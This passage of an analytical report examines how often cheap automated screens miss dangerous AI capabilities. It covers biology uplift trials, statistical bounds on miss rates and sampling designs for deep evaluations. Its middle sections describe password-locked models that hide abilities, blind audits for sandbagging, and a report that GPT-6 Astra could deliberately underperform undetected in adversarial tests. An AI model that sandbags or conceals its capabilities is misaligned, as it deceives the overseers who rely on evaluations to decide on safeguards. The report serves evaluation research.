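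Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle poorly written prompts much better. By a rough calculation, if all 60 people had used a workable combination and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the cloning task, twice the actual number. If the number in the AI group who completed all three core tasks had also doubled, to about eight, it would still have been well short of the 13 needed for a significant result against the internet group's five. A trial of this size could therefore produce another null result even with models that give much better advice.

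The trial remains evidence about mid-2025 models used by novices, and Active Site calls it a "snapshot". The reanalysis makes it a poor basis for clearing models from 2026. If a developer's new model scores far above the experts on a biology screen, the developer might dismiss the warning because earlier models with high scores gave novices no significant advantage. If the new model avoids the earlier mistakes, the developer could then release a capable model without the safeguards it needs.

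Poor prompts also make the results for the 2025 models harder to interpret. If a more practised user could have obtained the right fragments from the same models, some of the failures were due to the prompting, and the models might have been more capable than the trial suggested.

### A ten-person pilot

The Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, tested one model, OpenAI's o1. Ten laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a process that takes about three days. Five could use o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

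| Completed the task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| On the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

These results are consistent with uplift but also with no effect. If AI made no difference, chance would produce an advantage at least as large as the one on the first attempt 26% of the time, and at least as large as the one after two attempts half the time. With one first-attempt success in the internet group, Fisher's test would have given a significant result only if all five people with AI had succeeded on their first attempt.

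Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably made the two groups more alike. According to the pilot's report, the task was too easy to separate the groups well, since people without AI mostly managed it, but the experts' help made this hard to judge. In an earlier version of the study, a model that could handle video and audio often told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. A written screen could easily miss that kind of error.

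The pilot did not compare its results with an automated test of o1, so it doesn't provide a paired evaluation.

### Large gains on written and coding tasks

A study by SecureBio and the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI found much more uplift than the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports results from 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Participants with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

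Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. This compares each person with themselves, but it isn't random assignment. A separate group of 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding and multi-step tasks, each randomly assigned to one condition.

Overall, AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they rose by a larger factor than accuracy did. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. On one coding task about breaking down gene fragments, the average score rose from 17% to 78%.

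These gains are large, but they are weak evidence that the screens work, because most of the task sets were automated tests for AI models. If o3 does well on the VCT, we should expect people who can ask o3 for help to do better on it too. If the test overstates how much its questions matter in a laboratory, a trial that uses the same questions will overstate it too, so a proper check of a screen has to measure an outcome that isn't already part of the screen.

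The exception was a long virology task in which novices worked through the design of a biological agent in several parts. Those with AI scored 53% and those without it 58%, a difference that was not significant. A gain would have been hard to find because only about 15 people took part and the researchers gave everyone the key research paper, so people without AI didn't have to search for it. The instructions for one part also left out a section worth three of its ten grading criteria, so the researchers had to score people on the other seven. The result is therefore unclear and isn't good evidence that the models couldn't help.

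### Models alone and the people who use them

People using the models often did worse than the models did by themselves. The next table compares assisted novices with models working alone in the same study.

| Task set | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42% | 60.5% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | 49% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 41% on average |
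| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 28% | 11% on average, 21% for the best model |

On the first two sets, a novice would have done better by copying a model's answer, but many participants were reluctant to do that. About 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

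The gap between test scores and results was even more noticeable in the laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* points out that experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer. During the trial, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it increasingly thought it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

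The same gap appears in medicine. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a doctor. They were randomly assigned to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source of their choice.

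| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

In a trial of short conversations about everyday medical decisions, people with a model did no better than those who used other sources. Tests with simulated patients also failed to predict how real people would do, so developers who want to replace human participants with a second AI model have reason to be cautious. The trial's setting is too different for its numbers to apply to someone who spends months trying to make a weapon.

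The gap could also shrink as people learn to use AI. A model that gives novices little help today might give them much more after a year of practice or with a better tool built around it. A flag that was a false alarm would then become correct, even though the model had not changed.

### What false alarms say about misses

Most of the disagreements between tests and trials run in one direction, with high scores and little or no measured uplift.

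| Study | Models' own scores | Effect on people | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial, 2025 | High | No significant gain in completing the core tasks | False alarm |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, seven task sets | Mostly high | Better results with AI | Correct flag |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, long virology task | Mixed, because two models refused most or all prompts | No gain | Unclear |
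| Los Alamos pilot | No screen result | Too few people to tell | Not a pair |
| Medical trial | High for identifying conditions | No gain | False alarm, outside weapons domains |

False alarms don't affect the false-negative rate, but they reduce precision, which matters to a developer that has to pay for safeguards.

If the laboratory trial failed to detect real uplift, its models would move from false alarms to correct flags. Counting them as one case alongside the Amazon model that gave material uplift in the radiological domain would make two capable cases with no misses, and the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would fall from 95% to 78%. Even 78% would be too optimistic, because it would combine results from a keyword test and biology benchmarks. The Scale AI and SecureBio study couldn't add a third independent case because its participants used many of the same models as participants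 in the laboratory trial.

There is a reasonable argument that automated tests overstate danger more often than they miss it. Making a biological weapon takes both knowledge and practical skill, and a written test measures only the knowledge. We should therefore expect some models to score high but have no effect on novices, while a model that knows very little should rarely help much.

The trials can't confirm that argument, since their organisers mainly chose strong models, which a screen was unlikely to miss. A screen could produce the same false alarms because its cutoff is low, in which case it flags almost everything and misses very little, or because its scores are only loosely related to uplift, in which case it also misses many dangerous models. Only deep evaluations of low-scoring models could distinguish these cases.

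In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, novices assisted by AI models scored 28% on Humanity's Last Exam, while the best model alone scored 21%. A screen with a cutoff of 25% would have cleared every model that took the test alone, even though people using such models scored above it. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covered just 18 questions, most of which had nothing to do with weapons. The participants also had up to four hours per question, several models and the internet, and a few of them found the questions online. Still, a test in which a model answers a single prompt can underestimate what a person and several models can do together.

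### Several models, one pair

The laboratory trial offered models from three companies, but it provides only one paired evaluation because it randomised people to have access to either all of the models or none of them. The result therefore applies to the whole set and cannot be attributed to any single model.

Suppose 6% of people succeed with only the internet, one of three models raises this to 18%, and the other two make no difference. The trial's result would then depend on which model people chose.

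| Which model participants use | Success rate with AI |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses the helpful model | 18% |
| Equal numbers use each model | 10% |
| Everyone uses one of the others | 6% |

The first result would make the whole set of models look dangerous, and the last would make the same models look harmless. In the laboratory trial, OpenAI's models generated about 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. Comparing people who favoured different models wouldn't solve the problem, because people chose the models themselves and could switch at any time. Participants also received new models during the trial, GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the end.

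A trial that mixes flagged and unflagged models can also fail to reveal a miss, even when it finds uplift. This trial's models included some older and smaller ones, such as o4-mini. If a screen had cleared one of these and flagged the rest, the researchers couldn't have told from a large uplift whether the cleared model was capable or all the help had come from the others.

Counting such a trial as three pairs would also make the evidence look much stronger than it is. If the trial had found uplift and an analyst had recorded three correct flags, the upper bound on the miss rate would have been 63% instead of 95%.

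Offering several models is still a good way to study what an attacker could do, since an attacker can also use several. The trial cost $1.9 million, but METR says that most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model for the same participants to use costs little. Judging each model separately requires a separate group for each, as in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues. With groups of the same size as in the laboratory trial, testing each company's models separately would have taken about 306 people instead of 153. The three results would also not have been fully independent, because all three groups would have been compared with the same internet group. If that group had done unusually badly by chance, every company's models would have looked more helpful than they were.

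## Planted capabilities and abilities found on retesting

The human trials mostly tested strong models, so they could reveal few misses. To get around this, researchers can build models that are known to have an ability, hide that ability, and count how often a test finds it. Researchers have also retested ordinary models with better tools or larger budgets, and some found abilities that an earlier cheap test had missed.

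### Models that need a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. The experiment had four steps:

1. Choose an open model and, for most tasks, train it to do the task well.
2. Train it to give good answers when the password is present and to imitate a much weaker model when it is not.
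3. Try to recover the ability without the password, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples.
4. Compare the result with the model's score when it has the password.

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a model does on a test and what it can do. Nobody knows the gap for an ordinary model because nobody knows its best possible score, but testers can find that score for a password-locked model by entering the password.

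The tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, answering multiple-choice questions, explaining errors in code, and a toy exercise with sequences of simple functions. Recovery on the first four depended on what the researchers could train with.

| Training material | Ability recovered without the password |
|---|---|
| Good demonstrations | Nearly all, except in explaining code errors |
| Demonstrations from a weaker model | More than the weaker model's own ability, but often far from all |
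| Only a signal for right or wrong answers | Most of it in code tasks, but much less in maths when the visible ability was very poor |

A single good demonstration was often enough for tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. But experts may be unable to demonstrate a dangerous task well, especially if the model is better at it than they are. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that weak demonstrations also undermine some real safety tests. In 2024, for example, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

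### Later experiments

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a blind test. One team prepared five models, two of them with hidden abilities, and another team had to identify those two. The testers classified one of the five models correctly when they could not train the models, and two when they could. Training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in both models with hidden abilities, but the testers struggled because the same training sometimes improved models that had nothing hidden.

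That confusion matters less for a screen, because a developer looking for a model's highest score doesn't need to know why the first score was low. However, with only two models, both recovered, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is still 78%. Taylor and colleagues warned that the ten models in their practice and final games were too few to estimate a detection rate.

Models may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected in the company's adversarial tests.

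Two studies from 2026 tried to recover hidden abilities by changing a model's internal activity. One of them, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), tested eleven password-locked models and recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between their performance with and without the password, about as much as fine-tuning did. (A figure above 100% means that the model did slightly better than with the password.) On three models that Felix Hofstätter and colleagues had built, the method recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It recovered nothing when the lock was *circuit-breaking*, a different kind that disrupts the model's internal processing.

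Le and colleagues measured the password-locked models' internal activity while the password was present and used it as the target, an advantage that an evaluator of an ordinary model would lack. A correction fitted to one kind of lock also failed on other kinds.

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried to elicit the hidden capabilities without the password and also used models from Hofstätter's team. Their results show how much the best method depends on how the capabilities were locked.

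| Method | Password-locked, base model | Password-locked, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Training a few internal components | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

*The figures are final test accuracy, not the share of the gap recovered.*

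Fine-tuning had worked well in 2024, but here it did much worse on a password-locked model than putting examples in the prompt. On the circuit-broken base model, fine-tuning did better. Its weaker result on the password-locked model may be partly due to having fewer demonstrations, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions, while some of the related experiments by Niyigaba and colleagues used as few as four.

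### From recovered ability to a miss rate

Converting the share of an ability that a method recovers into a sensitivity requires a cutoff, because a screen either flags a whole model or doesn't. Suppose a model scores 20% when locked and 80% with the password, and the cutoff is 60%. The method then has to recover two thirds of the gap for the screen to flag the model. Recovering 94% of the gap gives a score of 76% and a correct flag, while recovering 44% gives a score of 46% and a miss.

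With the cutoff at two thirds of the gap, Le and colleagues' method would have flagged all eleven of their own models. If the results were independent, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be 24%. Adding the three outside models gives one miss in fourteen, or 7%, with an upper bound of 30%. These ranges are much narrower than anyone can get from published deep evaluations, and researchers could narrow them further by building more locked models, since 59 with no misses would bring the bound down to 5%.

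The bound would apply only to abilities hidden in that way. For example, a method might miss 7% of password-locked models and every circuit-broken one. If a fifth of the capable models that developers test in future resemble the circuit-broken kind and the rest resemble the password-locked kind, the method would miss 26% overall. If half resemble the circuit-broken kind, it would miss 54%. Testing the method on thousands of password-locked models would make the 7% estimate very precise but would not show how common each kind of hiding is outside the laboratory.

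Greenblatt and colleagues gave several reasons why their results might not carry over to ordinary models:

- A password-locked model can follow a simple rule about when to do well, but an ordinary model's failures may depend on the context in more complicated ways.
- The researchers had trained most of the models to do the task well before locking them, which may have made the ability easier to recover.
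- An ordinary model may never produce a good answer by chance, so training that rewards good answers has nothing to build on.

An ability hidden by a late round of training may be unusually easy to recover. To check this, the researchers also trained small models in the toy exercise to need the password from the start. Recovering the ability in those models took two to four times as many demonstrations as when it was hidden late. The number was still small, which is reassuring, but these were tiny models doing a very simple task.

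The experiments also leave out a common reason for low scores, which is an inadequate test setup. An ordinary model that isn't underperforming deliberately may still score low because it has no debugger, too little time or an unhelpful prompt. Retesting an ordinary model can test for these problems, but unlocking a password-locked model doesn't.

### Better tools for the same model

Google's Project Naptime is an early example. In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests, and concluded that current language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. The relevant test gave a model a program's source code and asked for an input that would make the program fail. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

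Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought this was unrealistically difficult. They retested models with room to reason, tools for reading and running code, and automatic checking of each answer. They also repeated the original test with up to 20 attempts, which lets us separate the effect of the tools from the effect of trying again. The next table gives scores on the tests for buffer overflows, a common type of memory error.

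| Model | Original test, 1 attempt | Original test, 20 attempts | With tools, 1 attempt | With tools, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the original test would have flagged none of the four models, and the new set-up with 20 attempts would have flagged two. Even this stronger test underestimated Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 when one added sentence explained the goal.

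The tools improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's results almost no further than more attempts already had. Glazunov and Brand suggested that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can use such an environment well. Better elicitation may therefore help strong models most, and those are the ones a safety screen most needs to catch.

On a harder group of tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76, but some problems had an unintended easy solution. After the researchers removed it, the increase was smaller, from 0.12 to 0.55. A retest can therefore overstate a hidden ability if it also makes a flaw in the test easier to exploit.

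Neither score shows that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. Glazunov and Brand thought that models still needed substantial progress before they could matter to working security researchers. Their retest showed that a cheap test had missed GPT-4 Turbo's ability to solve the test's problems, but not that the test had missed a model above a capability threshold.

In another retest, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reached 95% on a school-level hacking benchmark with simple prompting, tools and repeated attempts. Earlier teams had reported 29% and 72%. This result is harder to interpret because part of the difference may come from using different models.

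### Larger budgets

Evaluators usually limit the number of *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes during a task. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, describes retests of recent models with token budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, an average attempt cost about $10 and none cost more than $60, so a developer can prevent misses caused by low token limits far more cheaply than it can run a human trial. A full test costs more than these figures because it needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

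The effect can be large enough to change a verdict. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models in cybersecurity, the horizon rose from about two hours to about 14 when the token budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million. A screen with an eight-hour cutoff would clear such a model at the lower budget and flag it at the higher one. The exact figure of 14 hours is doubtful, because UK AISI says elsewhere that the longest task in its cyber suite is 12 hours.

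Larger token budgets don't always improve results. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The institute suggests that extra computation is most useful when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. If so, a token limit is more likely to make a cybersecurity test miss a capability than a written biology test.

UK AISI also reports that better elicitation can improve a model's performance by the same amount as using five to twenty times more training compute. That is more than the fourfold gain that triggered a comprehensive assessment under Anthropic's old policy, and testers could reveal it by improving the test set-up, without changing the model.

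### How far the set-up alone can move a score

The software around a model can greatly affect its test score. In 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% with the organisation's standard software and 99.9% with a set-up designed around features from the model's provider. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out, and it doesn't test dangerous abilities.

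The standard software lets a model keep only the notes it writes between requests. The other set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two best scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, so a fair comparison must use the same level for both.

| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Provider's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
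| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 36 percentage points higher with the provider's features than with the standard software at maximum effort, and 80 points higher at low effort. Any cutoff between 63% and 96% would clear Astra with the standard software and flag it with the provider's features, whatever the effort. At maximum effort, the standard run scored lower even though it cost more, about $26,000 compared with about $17,000.

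ARC Prize has good reason to keep the standard software, because it allows a fair comparison between companies' models. But users will have access to the provider's features, so a developer that runs a safety screen without them may clear a model that is much more capable in ordinary use.

### Contained challenges and real systems

The choice of tasks can hide a difference too. In 2026, Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on small contained challenges, on longer attack scenarios, and on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

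| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Contained: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Contained: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Contained: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Longer attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real software and hardware | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

Both models scored close to the maximum on the first two groups of contained challenges, which left little room to show progress. On real systems, Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. It did better than Sol in the groups that Irregular had labelled easy, medium and hard, but neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult group.

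Astra counts as a capable model for OpenAI's Critical threshold. Whether it would have been flagged based on the contained challenges depends on the scores required. A rule requiring at least 80% on either of the first two groups of challenges would flag Astra, but also Sol. A rule requiring at least 60% on all three groups would flag neither, because both models scored too low on evasion, and Astra would be a miss. These rules are invented, and OpenAI relied on much more than contained challenges, but they show that a strict rule can miss a capable model even when its average on some tests is nearly perfect.

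### The missing denominator

These retests prove that cheap tests can miss abilities a model has. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many retests found nothing. Three published cases could come from six retests or from 300, which would put the discovery rate at 50% or 1%.

Selective publication makes this worse. If *q* is the true share of retests that find a hidden ability, and researchers publish all of those but only a share *π* of the others, the share of published retests with a discovery is

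*q* / [*q* + *π*(1 − *q*)].

If one retest in ten finds something and researchers publish one in twenty of the rest, 69% of published retests will report a discovery.

Some null results are published. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR retested two models with coding tools that their developers had built for them, and found no significant improvement over its own simpler tools for either model. Quadrupling the token budget for one model barely changed the result. METR had also tried such tools on several earlier models without seeing major gains, but it reports those attempts in a footnote, where anyone counting null results could easily miss them. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* similarly found that changing the software around a coding model moved its success rate by no more than eight percentage points.

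A study that fixes its comparisons in advance and reports all of them is a better basis for estimating a rate. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three set-ups on a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst set-up was six points for GPT-5.5 and about ten points or more for the other four models. For Claude Opus 4.7 it was 14 points, or 28 after excluding attempts affected by a software fault. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the set-up, but reported that the prediction was wrong.

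The four-in-five figure has a known denominator, but it isn't a miss rate, because a ten-point gap can cause a miss only if a cutoff lies inside it. Chance would create some gap between the best and worst of three set-ups even if they were equally good. One of the three also had different tools from the other two.

A register of all retests would extend this approach to safety tests. Before running each retest, evaluators would record the model version, the first score and cutoff, the tools and budget, and why they chose that model. Afterward, they would add the result, whatever it was. This information would be difficult to reconstruct from published papers. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of research that evaluates language models, found that only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of the evaluation. NAAIMES (2026), a guide from an international network for outside evaluators,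 already covers elicitation experiments, so a rule about registering them would fit well there.

The register would provide different rates depending on what else it recorded. If it listed retests of 40 unflagged models, and deep evaluations confirmed a dangerous capability in four of them, the false omission rate among those models would be at least 4/40, or 10%. Calculating the false-negative rate would also require the number of capable models that the screen caught. If the screen caught 16 in the same group of tested models, it missed 4 of 20 capable models, or 20%.

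Both figures would be too low if the retests also missed some abilities. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a lack of improvement with more computation may reflect a real limit of the model or a limit imposed by the test. Experiments with planted abilities could measure how much a retest misses. If a retest finds 80% of planted abilities, the four discoveries suggest five capable models among the 40, which raises the estimated false-negative rate to 5/21, or 24%. This correction assumes that real abilities are as easy to find as planted ones.

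## Study designs that would narrow the estimate

A register would show how many retests found nothing, but the retested models wouldn't be a fair sample if evaluators picked them because they looked interesting. A developer can get a fair sample by choosing some of its unflagged models at random for deep evaluation.

### Which new pair is worth most

Suppose a screen flags ten of 30 models, and deep evaluations find that eight of those ten are capable. Two of the 20 unflagged models are also capable, though the developer doesn't know this. The screen has missed two of the ten capable models, so its true false-negative rate is 20%.

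A deep evaluation of another flagged frontier model would probably find it capable, which would only lower the miss rate from 20% to 18% (2/11). Finding one more miss would instead raise it to 27% (3/11). A deep evaluation is also more informative when the result is hard to predict. A model far below the cutoff is probably harmless, while one just below it could easily be capable, so models just below the cutoff are usually the best to verify.

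A simulation by Cronin and Vickers shows that the choice of which patients to verify can matter more than how many are verified. They simulated 5,000 patients and estimated how well a test ranked ill patients above healthy ones, on a scale where the true value was 0.75. When they verified 10% of the patients, spread fairly evenly across all scores, 95% of the estimates were between 0.68 and 0.82. When they verified 60% but hardly anyone with a score in the bottom 40%, that range widened to 0.55 to 0.82.

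### Choosing unflagged models at random

*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple design for algorithms that search medical records for a disease. Reviewers check every patient the algorithm flags and a random sample of the rest. Each unflagged patient found to have the disease counts as 1/*π* missed cases, where *π* is that patient's probability of being selected for the sample.

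The same weights work for AI models. Each capable unflagged model adds 1/*π* to the count with probability *π* and otherwise adds nothing, so it adds one on average. The expected count is therefore the true number of missed models, even if the developer verified flagged models far more often. If every unflagged model has some chance of selection, a random draw also guarantees that results are missing at random, which the Begg-Greenes correction has to assume.

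In the example, if the developer verifies five of the 20 unflagged models, each of the five counts as four. The chance that both capable models are among the 15 left unverified is 15/20 × 14/19, or 55%.

| Random deep evaluations | Chance of finding neither capable model | Same chance if deep evaluations detect only 60% of capable models | Upper bound on missed models if none are found | Upper bound on the false-negative rate |
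|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 72% | 8 | 50% |
| 10 | 24% | 49% | 3 | 27% |
| 15 | 5% | 30% | 2 | 20% |

The bounds assume that deep evaluations are always right. Each bound is the largest number of capable models that would still leave at least a 5% chance of deep evaluations finding none. Tang and colleagues use an exact bound of this kind, with a stricter 2.5% limit, when reviewers find no missed cases.

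These bounds would hold even if the 20 models weren't independent, for example if several were near-copies, because the uncertainty comes from the draw. But the bounds apply only to these 20 models, and extending them to the next model requires assuming that it resembles those 20.

Weighting removes the bias from selection but leaves a lot of uncertainty. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, ignoring the selection overstated sensitivity by 13 percentage points on average, and weighting reduced the error to about half a point. They also tested the design on breast cancer patients whose records had all been reviewed, so they knew the algorithm's true sensitivity for recurrence within five years, which was 68%. Estimates from random samples of 175 unflagged patients averaged 69% but mostly ranged from 56% to 85%.

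Studies of cervical cancer screening have used random verification too. *Inclusion of HPV testing in routine cervical cancer screening* reports a German study of 8,466 women in which doctors examined 250 randomly chosen women who had tested negative on both screening tests. *Approaches to triage optimization in HPV primary screening* describes the much larger ATHENA study, which also selected a random subset of women with two negative results.

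The developer has to use the models selected in the random draw. When Tang and colleagues made the odds of verification just 1.2 times as high for ill patients as for healthy ones with similar risk scores, the estimates became biased and the intervals less reliable. Replacing a selected model with a more convenient one could cause the same problem.

Some selected models may still have no result, for example because a trial fails. In an Indian screening study, *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, 781 women came for an examination but only 670 had biopsy results. The researchers weighted the 670 to represent all 781, separately for each combination of screening results. This is reasonable, but it again assumes that the missing cases resemble the others with the same screening results.

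### Favouring models near the cutoff

A developer can also give models near the cutoff a higher chance of selection. Suppose eight of the 20 unflagged models are just below the cutoff and 12 are far below it. The next table compares three ways to choose five of the 20, depending on where the two capable models are.

| Location of the two capable models | Chance of finding neither: five at random | Three near, two far | Four near, one far |
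|---|---|---|---|
| Both near the cutoff | 55% | 36% | 21% |
| One near, one far | 55% | 52% | 46% |
| Both far below | 55% | 68% | 83% |

Weighted sampling helps a lot if the capable models missed by the screen scored just below its threshold. It works badly if they scored very low because they refused to answer, deliberately underperformed or lacked the right tools. If only one of the 12 lowest-scoring models gets a deep evaluation and it proves capable, it would count as 12 missed models, so the estimate would be very unstable.

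A formula that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 shows how to divide the sample between groups to estimate the number of missed models most precisely. According to *Optimal two-phase sampling designs for generalized raking estimators with multiple parameters* (2025), the number sampled from each group should be proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation. For a yes-or-no result with probability *p*, the standard deviation is √[*p*(1 − *p*)]. If each model near the cutoff has a 25% chance of being capable and each model far below it has a 2% chance, the formula gives 3.4 models near the cutoff and 1.6 far below, or about three and two.

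The developer has to guess those chances, and the gain may be small. Tang and colleagues used a first random sample to decide whether to favour some patients in the second. Even when missed cases were strongly concentrated among patients with high risk scores, this method reduced the average error by only about 4%. In the breast cancer data, it didn't consistently beat plain random sampling. For a developer with 20 unflagged models, it seems sensible to slightly favour those near the cutoff when choosing which to evaluate deeply, and to include at least one or two of the others.

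### A cheaper test in the middle

An intermediate test can help evaluators decide where to use the deep evaluations. It could be a few hours of testing by an expert, or an automated test with better tools, more compute and a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

Suppose an intermediate test catches 80% of the capable models that the screen missed and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Of the 20 models that the screen didn't flag, it will flag an average of 3.4, of which 1.6 are capable. The developer can deeply evaluate all of these, plus two chosen at random from the rest. This takes about five deep evaluations, as in the random design, but raises the chance of finding at least one capable model from 45% to at least 96%.

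The gain depends on the screen and the intermediate test having different weaknesses. If both use the same poor prompts, the intermediate test might catch only 20% of the capable models the screen missed, and it would then miss both capable models 64% of the time. The two random deep evaluations provide only a weak check on this because they cover so few models.

### Going back to older and open-weight models

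Developers can collect pairs from older models that still run, without waiting for new releases. Outside researchers can test *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Zhang points out that developers can't recall these models after release. This is a serious problem for safety, but it also means that researchers can keep an exact copy for years and remove its refusals by fine-tuning.

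Open-weight models are also strong enough to be worth testing. Zhang cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that these models trail the best closed models by six months to a year. On a 2025 test of practical biology knowledge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, the company's best closed model in the comparison.

Very old models are less useful because nearly all of them will be below the capability threshold and won't affect the false-negative rate. The best candidates come from the period when models were first approaching that threshold, because some are likely to be capable and some of those may have scored below the cheap test's cutoff.

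A good record on older models may not carry over to new ones. Newer models may be better at recognising tests or may need longer to show what they can do, and the screen may have changed. If a screen missed none of ten older capable models, a uniform prior and full weight on that record give an expected miss rate of 8% for new models, with a 95th percentile of 24%. If the ten results count as only two results from new models, the figures rise to 25% and 63%. A miss on an older model would still be useful, because it would reveal a kind of failure to look for in new ones.

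### Fixing the cutoffs in advance

For each pair, the developer should choose a cutoff for the screen and a rule for the deep evaluation before it sees the results. Otherwise it could turn a miss into a correct flag by lowering the cutoff slightly.

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers part of this. It has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, including the test's design, elicitation methods and comparison with human performance. For full credit, a report must give the scores that would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and disclose whether the developer chose them before running the test. It must also describe what evidence would have changed the overall conclusion, and whether the developer had registered this publicly or with a credible third party. Developers may still change their interpretation later if they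 acknowledge the change.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard, which all three reports predated. None of the reports described concrete results that would have overturned its conclusion, and none gave full details of elicitation.

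Better reporting would make existing pairs of screens and deep evaluations easier to use but wouldn't create new ones. STREAM's first version is for benchmarks, not red teaming or uplift trials, and none of its criteria requires a matching deep evaluation. It also assesses only reporting quality, so a developer could meet every criterion with a poor screen.

### What practitioners say about uplift trials

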